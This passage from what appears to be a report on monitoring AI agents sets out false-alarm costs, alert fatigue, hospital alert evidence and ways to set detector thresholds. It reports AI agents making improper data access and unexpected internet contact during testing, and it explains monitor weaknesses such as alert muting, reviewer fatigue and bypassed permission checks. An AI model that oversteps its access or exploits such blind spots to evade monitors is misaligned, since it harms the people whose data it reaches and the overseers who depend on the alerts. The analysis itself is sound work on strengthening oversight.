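Scale is part of the explanation, since OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise 100,000 false alarms for every billion runs. One reviewer checking 12 alerts an hour would need about four years of work to get through them. A hospital has far less traffic and might be able to check its alerts the same day.

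Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar incidents on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The article doesn't give the search's recall, so readers can't judge how likely it was to miss such incidents.

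OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the same hearing that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and has an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. He said this was why the government of New South Wales was warned much faster about another improper access, within 48 hours. By then, according to the state's premier, an agent had already accessed a research database at the office for crime statistics.

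## What false alarms cost

A more sensitive monitor would catch some unsafe actions sooner, but it would also raise more false alarms. Each one takes a reviewer's time and may delay a legitimate action or put an innocent employee under suspicion. It can also make people less attentive to the next alert, which may be real.

### Time, delay and suspicion

How long a false alarm takes depends on what the recipient has to do. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge a pop-up about antibiotics for sinusitis. Erbacher's security analysts spend five minutes on each alert. In a survey described in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four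 hours from detecting unusual behaviour to completing the investigation and remediation. The hospital's second detector raises 1,000 false alarms a month, which would take about 2 hours at seven seconds each, 83 hours at five minutes each and 4,000 hours at four hours each.

The 4,000 hours is surely too high. The four-hour figure measures elapsed time rather than working time, and it includes repairs after real incidents. The survey also covers all kinds of anomalies, many of them unrelated to AI agents. Abnormal AI, which commissioned the survey, sells anomaly detection, according to the announcement of its *2026 Attack Landscape Report*, so it benefits if security teams feel overstretched. However, the obstacles that respondents named most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity, and these findings don't help sell such a product.

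A false alarm that delays treatment can harm a patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard for doctors to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and in other cases doctors stopped the warfarin unintentionally. Bell and colleagues report that no bad outcome followed. A detector that blocks an AI agent's orders could cause the same kind of delay.

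Denials show that a classifier is useful only if someone has checked that they were correct. Anthropic reports that its classifier denied something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But at the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured in March, false alarms alone would produce a denial in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions and the errors were independent.

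Unwarranted suspicion of legitimate users is harder to measure, and there seem to be no published figures for it. A healthcare security leader quoted by Help Net Security gave the example of an authorised user who logs in several times in three months and then stays away for six months or a year. A detector that flags the user's return casts suspicion on someone who is doing their job. The people who use an agent most also get the most false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1% per action, a clerk whose requests lead to 200 actions a month gets about 24 false alarms a year, while a colleague with 20 actions a month gets two or three. A manager who ranked staff by number of alerts would investigate the busiest people first.

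### How lost attention lowers recall

Unless a detector blocks actions by itself, an alert does nothing until someone reads it, believes it and acts. The recall of the whole system therefore has two factors:

System recall = detector's recall × share of true alerts that people act on

Alert fatigue lowers the second factor. Suppose the hospital's reviewers are so used to false alarms that they act on only half of the true alerts. The detector still flags 90% of unsafe actions, but the hospital deals with only 45% of all unsafe actions. Retesting the detector would not reveal the problem, because the test would compare the detector's alerts with the truth without involving the reviewers.

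A detector with lower recall can therefore protect patients better. A stricter detector, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raises about 100 false alarms a month instead of 1,000. If reviewers act on 90% of its true alerts, system recall is 63%. The result depends on the share of true alerts that reviewers act on. The shares used in this comparison are invented, and evaluations of agent detectors rarely measure them.

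The formula uses the average rate at which reviewers dismiss true alerts, but that rate will vary from alert to alert. Reviewers are probably most likely to dismiss true alerts that resemble earlier false alarms. For example, a doctor's improper opioid order might raise an alert and still get through because it looks like the last 20 orders from the palliative-care team.

False alarms from one detector may also reduce attention to others. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* (Kostić, Krpan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model with many unspecific warnings would make clinicians engage less with all safety alerts. The paper offers this as a judgement, without data, but even a small effect could matter. If a hospital's medication software gives 100 true warnings a month and the share that doctors heed falls from 60% to 50%, the hospital would lose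 10 catches, while the new agent detector could add at most 9.

### Medication alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with alerts in prescribing software. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it for problems such as allergies and drug interactions, and shows a warning that the doctor can usually override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from the previous two decades, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. A more recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), describes as robust the finding that doctors override more than 90% of interaction alerts. That overstates the agreement between studies, since the range for interaction alerts in the older review starts at 56%.

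A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention, because many alerts deserve to be overridden. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
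| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Judges within a study usually agreed (kappa 0.79 to 0.97). But each study used its own criteria and set of alerts, which probably explains more of the spread from 0% to 95% than how careful the doctors were.

Alerts can also be correct but useless. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), only 5.8% of 1,799 displayed alerts were both appropriate in content and relevant to the patient. Most of the rest were pharmacologically correct but made no difference to the patient's treatment. An agent detector can fail in the same way when it correctly flags a session as unusual but the session is harmless.

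In one study reviewed by Poly and colleagues, adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate alert overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. An older study of primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts inappropriate, most often because the combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. It assessed the risk of injury and did not count actual injuries.

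According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides appear to be appropriate. As a rough estimate, of every 100 alerts, doctors rightly dismiss 76, wrongly dismiss 14 and accept 10. Even if all 10 accepted alerts were correct, doctors would have acted on only about 41% of the alerts that deserved action.

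Fatigue may not have caused all of the wrong dismissals, since a doctor can read an alert carefully and still misjudge the risk. Some newer studies suggest that doctors are selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 882 of 2,361 cases (37%). The study's counts imply that they overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% of the time when the patient had not. We would not expect that difference if doctors were dismissing the alert without reading it, although earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

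An override may also be a decision to do something else first. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they gave was that they would repeat the measurement, which is sensible before changing treatment. But that reason is also convenient to click, and the override count doesn't show who took a second reading. Acceptance rates can mislead too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later entered the same order again, so the study counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override.

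To demonstrate alert fatigue, a study has to show that attention falls as alerts accumulate. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. This is consistent with fatigue, but visits with many alerts probably involve sicker patients and busier doctors, which could also reduce attention to each alert.

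### Bedside monitors and sepsis warnings

Bedside monitors in intensive care raise far more alarms than prescribing software does. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820 device alarms per adult patient per day, or one every 1.8 minutes. Most need no response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that fewer than 23% of alarms are actionable. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that 72% to 99% were non-actionable in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews.

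An alarm can be correct and still be non-actionable. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. If a monitor correctly reports a brief dip in oxygen but the level recovers before anyone arrives, the alarm is non-actionable. These percentages therefore reflect the burden on nurses, and a device maker could not derive a false-positive rate from them.

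In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, linked poor alarm management to patient deaths, according to *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026). *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive-care nurses had alarm-related stress and sleep problems.

Sepsis prediction is closer to agent monitoring, because a model scores an electronic record and interrupts someone when the score is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record systems, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 hospital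 visits at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision, counting visits | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

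MetroHealth had the best AUROC but not the best precision, because sepsis was rarest there. The last row shows a heavier burden than the precision figures because it counts every score above the threshold, so a patient whose score stays high for hours produces repeated alerts.

The true results may be worse than these. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, since the model has no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would reduce recall from 60% to 42%. The alerts may also have inflated precision, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis.

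Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the same model on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston in their preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions. They think the second ratio is probably unsustainable in routine care. Both studies measured conditions for alert fatigue but not fatigue itself, because the model ran silently in the Boston study and Wong and colleagues did not record how staff responded to alerts.

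Misuse of agents is presumably much rarer than sepsis. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with the sepsis model's error rates at MetroHealth would have a precision of about 1.5%.

### Cutting the number of alerts

The best evidence that fewer alerts can be safer comes from a trial that Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues published in 2024, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. Nine Dutch intensive-care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% (95% interval, 5% to 18%) after adjustment for differences between patients and units. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients also had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

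But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The new software removed alerts in those five and introduced them in the other four. The 12% combines both effects, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from removing the less important warnings. The trial does show that a short list of serious warnings can change which drugs doctors give.

How forcefully an alert interrupts also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels:

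| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but accounted for only 1.3% of the stopped prescriptions. Removing them would spare doctors many interruptions and lose very little, unless some of the ignored reminders were right. The high figure for mandatory alerts shows that they are hard to get past but, as the warfarin trial illustrates, doesn't show whether the prescriptions were wrong.

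A more accurate detector could reduce alerts without this trade-off, but some reports of success are ambiguous. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes how Sheba Medical Center in Israel introduced MedAware, a commercial machine-learning system. Compared with the hospital's older rules, MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. If "eight times as many" refers to the total, the result is impressive. If it is a rate per alert, like the figure for relevance, MedAware prompted only about 8% as many changes overall. Doctors would still be less tired, but whether patients were safer would depend on how important the lost changes were.

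Silencing repeated alerts is another option. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting a patient's sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though precision would stay low. Tuttle and colleagues found that with the same mute, the average AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can mask the later alert that would have come shortly before the sepsis. However, AUROC doesn't show how many patients would have gone without any timely warning. A dishonest clerk could exploit a misuse detector that went silent for the rest of the day after one alert, by triggering a harmless alert in the morning and browsing freely afterwards.

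Some false alarms come from software faults, which can be fixed without lowering recall. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert for hospital admissions that also fired when outpatient staff opened a patient's record. A hospital should look for such faults before raising the threshold, because a higher threshold also removes true alerts.

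### People against a classifier

Anthropic's August 2026 study tested whether people notice danger among routine prompts. Without the classifier, Anthropic's coding agent asks the user for permission before it runs many commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

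The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts allow a full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught just 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They might have done better with only a few prompts to read, but the study didn't test that.

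Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, and it is more direct evidence than an override rate because testers should have refused every one of these commands. But they approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so most of their failure must have another cause. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or not understood the commands. Part of the decline could also come from differences between testers, if those who rushed were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

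Working in a test environment, with no code or customers of their own to protect, could have made the testers careless. The dangerous commands were also unusually clear, whereas the same classifier let through most unsafe actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. The comparison also leaves out false blocks, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it wants customers to use the classifier. It says that business customers who do so ship about 25% more pull requests. It also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and suggests that many click through reflexively. But a high approval rate, like a high override rate, doesn't by itself show that people are inattentive. If 99.9% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of the prompts.

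Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more revealing. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Hospital staff behave similarly. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of automated medicine cabinets, cites research in which inconveniences such as queuing led nurses to override the cabinet's controls. When staff bypass a detector, its recall for those sessions is zero, regardless of how it performed in tests.

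Anthropic's comparison of real sessions favoured the classifier, but it covers only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. A language model also graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The controlled study avoids the last two problems because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

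The closest clinical equivalent is a doctor who signs every order that an agent drafts. Like a permission prompt, each draft needs approval whether or not anything looks suspicious, so the task is like reviewing the output of a detector that flags everything. Doctors have medical training and are responsible for the patient, so they would probably reject a tenfold overdose more often than the testers rejected dangerous commands, and it would be wrong to apply the 13.6% to them. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over, since a doctor on a busy ward could see 50 correct drafts before the first bad one. A hospital could test this by inserting a wrong draft at a random point in a session on a simulated record system.

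### Tolerating false alarms when harm is severe

There is a good argument for accepting very low precision when a miss could kill someone. At five minutes per alert, reviewers using the hospital's second detector would spend a little over nine hours for each true alert. If a true alert prevents a fatal overdose, few people would call that time wasted. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, even though most alarms from the available tools are false.

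The argument assumes that someone acts on the true alerts. If reviewers act on only half of them, the hospital spends nearly 19 hours of review on each unsafe action it stops, and the actions flagged by the other half go ahead as if there were no detector. If doctors also start ignoring their allergy warnings, the detector could do more harm than good. Missed alerts matter most when the unsafe actions would cause severe harm.

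However, people don't ignore alerts altogether. Bell and colleagues found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts. That evidence is weaker than the total suggests, since only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit and most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria. But single alerts can work well. After clinicians began to see the sinusitis pop-up, which took them about seven seconds each time, the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%.

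Whether the hospital should tolerate 1,000 false alarms a month therefore depends a lot on who receives them. A reviewer with no other duties could check them all in about half the hours of a full-time job. The same alerts would be intolerable as pop-ups for doctors while they are prescribing. That reviewer could still grow careless when 99 of every 100 alerts are false, and the studies of doctors and nurses don't show how quickly that would happen.

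The response to an alert can also be milder when precision is low. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert indicating a one-in-four to one-in-eight chance of sepsis at some point during the stay could put the patient on a watchlist instead of prompting immediate treatment. Similarly, a hospital could hold an agent's order for a possibly lethal dose until a pharmacist has seen it, and leave an odd record search for the next day's audit. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) favoured matching how much an alert interrupts them to how urgent it is.

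In the same study, administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident. Clinicians wanted alerts to change treatment and improve outcomes. An alert that everyone ignores can meet the administrators' standard. A hospital can test its detector against the clinicians' standard by mixing a few known unsafe cases into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they act on.

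## Setting the alert threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more unsafe actions but also raises more false alarms, so a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one unsafe action. It can assign a weight to each kind of error and calculate the threshold from those weights, or it can start from the number of alerts its reviewers can read.

### The expected-cost rule

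Suppose that an action has probability p of being unsafe, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs m. Flagging the action costs c if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)c. Ignoring it costs m if it is unsafe, so the expected cost of ignoring it is pm. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)c < pm, which rearranges to:

Flag if p > c / (c + m)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every action with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.1%. Nearly all alerts close to that threshold would be false, but sending them would still be the right policy.

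Only the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error matters, so the hospital can measure them in money, staff time or harm to patients. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy is the special case in which both errors are equally bad and the threshold is 50%. They had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

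The harm assigned to a miss, m, should include only harm that an alert would have prevented. If an audit finds an overdose after the patient has taken it, the alert can prevent only a repeat. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, it is worth giving only to people whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, an alert that prevents half as much harm needs a threshold about twice as high.

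Costs also have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, criticises a well-known German credit dataset that assigns a bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank lends no money in either case, so its cash position is the same and the two costs should be equal. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted the 10 minutes spent reviewing a false alarm but not the same time spent reviewing a true alert. It can correct this by subtracting 10 minutes from m, which makes almost no difference when the harm is severe.

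### Calibrated probabilities

The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, about 2% of the actions the detector scores at 2% are unsafe. A detector can rank actions well without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by 10. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needed.

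Detectors trained on balanced data will usually give probabilities that are far too high for deployment. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

Odds in deployment = odds from the detector × (deployment prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions gives an action a 90% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 9 to 1. In the report's hospital example, only 10 of 100,000 monthly actions are unsafe, and adjusting for this lower prevalence changes the odds to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, this action would fall just below the alert threshold. The adjustment assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and new tools or tasks can easily make that assumption false.

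Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. Reviewers would have to read 10,000 actions scored at about 0.1% to expect ten unsafe ones, and chance alone could make their estimate wrong by a factor of two. The hospital has only ten unsafe actions a month in total. It is more practical to treat the detector's output as a ranking, measure the errors at a few candidate thresholds and compare their total costs.

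### Comparing two thresholds

Suppose the hospital is choosing between a loose threshold and a strict one for the same detector:

| Per month | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Unsafe actions missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 |
| Time spent on false alarms, at 10 minutes each | 167 hours | 8 hours |

The errors add up to m + 1,000c at the loose threshold and 4m + 50c at the strict one. The loose threshold is better if 3m is more than 950c, which means a miss must be more than about 317 times as bad as a false alarm. At 10 minutes per false alarm, that is about 53 hours of review for each additional unsafe action caught. Most people would accept that much review to prevent a fatal overdose, but perhaps not to catch a clerk looking up a neighbour's test results.

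The break-even ratio depends on prevalence, π, and on how recall and the false-positive rate change between the thresholds:

Break-even m / c = (1 − π) / π × (difference in false-positive rates) / (difference in recall)

With five unsafe actions a month instead of ten, the loose threshold would be better only if a miss were worse than about 633 false alarms. The break-even ratio also depends on how precisely recall is measured. If the hospital had tested the detector on 52 unsafe cases, as many as Anthropic had, the difference in recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 43 percentage points. With ten unsafe actions a month, that would put the break-even ratio between roughly 220 and 540. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms could still choose the loose threshold, but one that considers it as bad as 300 would need more test cases to decide.

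The comparison also leaves out alert fatigue. If reviewers acted on only half of the true alerts at the loose threshold but 90% at the strict one, they would stop more unsafe actions with the strict threshold (5.4 a month against 4.5), and it would be the better choice however much harm a missed action causes.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a standard way of evaluating medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They begin with the threshold probability, pₜ, which is the lowest risk at which a patient or doctor would choose to act. A threshold of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so it implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit uses those odds to convert false positives into the same unit as true ones:

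Net benefit = TP / n − FP / n × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of cases, and pₜ / (1 − pₜ) equals c / m.

Vickers and colleagues use the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. A tenth of them have a dangerous cancer, and a second test has 40% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Among 100 men, the second test finds 4 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 men. At a threshold of 10%, the 9 false positives together count as one lost true positive, so the net benefit is 3 per 100 men, equivalent to finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving all 100 men a biopsy would have a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, giving everyone a biopsy would be better, with a net benefit of about 5.3 per 100 men compared with 3.5 for the second test.

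For the hospital's agent, the equivalent of a biopsy for everyone is a human review of every action. This table gives net benefit as a number of true alerts a month:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag nothing | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −4 | −191 | −19,988 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.5 | −1 | −990 |
| 317 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | −305 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | −90 |
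| 1,000,000 | 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |

A decision curve plots each of these options as a line against the threshold probability. A detector with excellent recall can still do more harm than good, as the loose threshold does when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

How much a detector helps depends on what would happen without it. Anthropic describes its coding agent's permission classifier as a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

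Running the detector is also a burden, which Vickers and colleagues call test harm. The evaluator estimates how many cases would be worth testing with a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the hospital would run a perfect monitor on a million actions to find one unsafe action, the monthly test harm equals the benefit of a tenth of a true alert.

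Researchers often misread decision curves by picking the threshold at which their model looks best. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* describes a model that might seem suitable for thresholds between 25% and 50%, but doctors typically recommend a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, where using the model would do harm. The hospital can use net benefit to choose between its loose and strict thresholds, but it must decide how to weigh a miss against a false alarm before it looks at the results.

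Test data with too many attacks can also inflate net benefit. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses a similar problem in medical studies that include a higher proportion of sick people than the population does. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the loose threshold has a net benefit of 45 true alerts per 100 actions on a balanced test, but a negative net benefit in the hospital.

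The treatment of uncertainty is more open to dispute. Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance matters little when someone has to choose now. A person in a hurry should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes rather than one that has averaged 35, even if the difference could be due to chance. That seems right for a choice between two thresholds that are equally easy to use. But a hospital can often postpone the choice to run more tests, and it then needs to know how uncertain the result is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) includes confidence intervals among its additions to the method.

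### Alert budgets

Many hospitals will not have agreed on how much weight to give a missed unsafe action, but will know how many hours their reviewers have. They can use those hours to set the number of alerts, then choose the detector that finds the most unsafe actions within that number. The detector needs to rank actions well, but its probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

If the detector's scores follow bell curves that roughly fit both of the thresholds above, the results for different budgets would be approximately:

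| Review time a month | Alerts | Unsafe actions found, out of 10 | Chance that the lowest-ranked alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 60 | 6 | 2% |
| 20 hours | 120 | 7 | 0.9% |
| 40 hours | 240 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 168 hours | 1,009 | 9 | 0.07% |

A budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If reviewers stop after 120 alerts, they leave unread some actions with almost a 1% chance of being unsafe. By the expected-cost rule, that makes sense only if a miss is less than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the hospital needs the reviewers more urgently elsewhere. If managers believe a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the table supports hiring more reviewers.

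The order in which reviewers read the alerts also matters. Suppose the hospital uses the loose threshold, which raises 1,009 alerts a month, but has time to review only 120. If reviewers read them in no particular order, they would find about one unsafe action a month. With the strict threshold, which raises 56 alerts, they would find six. If they sorted the 1,009 alerts by score and read the top 120, they would find about seven. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers adapt net benefit to such shortages by counting only the benefit that a hospital can achieve with its actual resources.

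Flores and colleagues warn against metrics based on a fixed number of alerts when each decision could be made separately. Such metrics make sense only if more cases deserve action than the budget allows. In a quiet month, reviewers might read 120 alerts when only 40 were worth the time. If an attacker hijacked the agent and used it to take 300 unsafe actions in a month, the same limit would leave most of them unread. A hospital can reduce both problems by treating the budget as an average and bringing in extra reviewers whenever the number of high-scoring actions jumps.

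### Two-stage screening

A second stage can remove many of the false alarms from a loose threshold before anyone has to read them. It examines only the actions that the first stage flagged, and the hospital gets an alert only if both stages flag the action. Write R₁ and F₁ for the first stage's recall and false-positive rate. Among the actions that the first stage flags, let R₂ be the share of unsafe ones that the second stage also flags, and F₂ the share of harmless ones. Then:

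Combined recall = R₁ × R₂

Combined false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

Suppose the second stage keeps 95% of the true alerts from the loose threshold and dismisses 95% of the false ones. Combined recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. The hospital gets about 50 false alarms a month, the same as with the strict threshold, but catches about 8.6 unsafe actions instead of 6.

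The evaluator has to measure R₂ and F₂ on the actions that the first stage flags, because these are not typical of all traffic. Different detectors often flag the same harmless actions. Suppose each stage would have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate if it ran alone on all of the hospital's traffic. If their errors were independent, the combination would have 81% recall and about 10 false alarms a month. But if both stages wrongly flagged cancer patients' very high doses, the second stage might also flag half of the first stage's false alarms, leaving 500 a month. Correlated errors could also raise recall above 81%. If both stages missed the same unsafe actions, the combination would still catch 90% of them all.

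In a month of ordinary traffic, the loose threshold flags about 1,000 harmless actions, which is enough to measure F₂ well. It flags only nine unsafe actions, so the hospital would have to estimate R₂ mainly from faults it inserts itself.

Clearing 95% of false alarms is realistic, since the second stage of Anthropic's classifier clears about that share on real traffic. However, that stage keeps only about 89% of the true alerts on real overeager actions, which would give the hospital a combined recall of 80% instead of 85.5%.

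Anthropic gives both stages the same input and changes only the final instruction. The second stage takes little extra compute because the system can reuse most of the first stage's processing. But it gets no new evidence, so it can't correct a mistake that comes from missing information. A hospital's second stage might do better if it could look up the patient's diagnosis or the clerk's appointments. Those lookups would be too slow or expensive to run for every action.

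### Matching the response to the harm

An alert doesn't have to mean a full investigation. The hospital can log an action for a later audit, queue it for review the same day, hold it until a pharmacist confirms it, or block it. A cheap response makes sense at a lower probability than an expensive one. The hospital should move up to a stronger response when:

p / (1 − p) > extra cost if the action is harmless / extra harm prevented if it is unsafe

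The following example uses invented numbers. It assumes that an unsafe medication order does as much harm as losing 100 hours of staff time, and it includes delays to treatment in the cost of each response:

| Response | Cost if the order is harmless | Share of harm prevented if it is unsafe | Use when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log for a later audit | 0.1 minutes | 5% | 0.03% |
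| Queue for same-day review | 10 minutes | 40% | 0.5% |
| Hold until a pharmacist confirms | 30 minutes | 70% | 1.1% |
| Block until someone investigates | 240 minutes | 95% | 12% |

All the thresholds depend on how severe the harm would be. If the harm were 100 times greater, as it might be for a possibly lethal dose, the hospital should block the order at a probability of about 0.14%. Elkan shows the same effect with card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount. With his figures for the other outcomes, a bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

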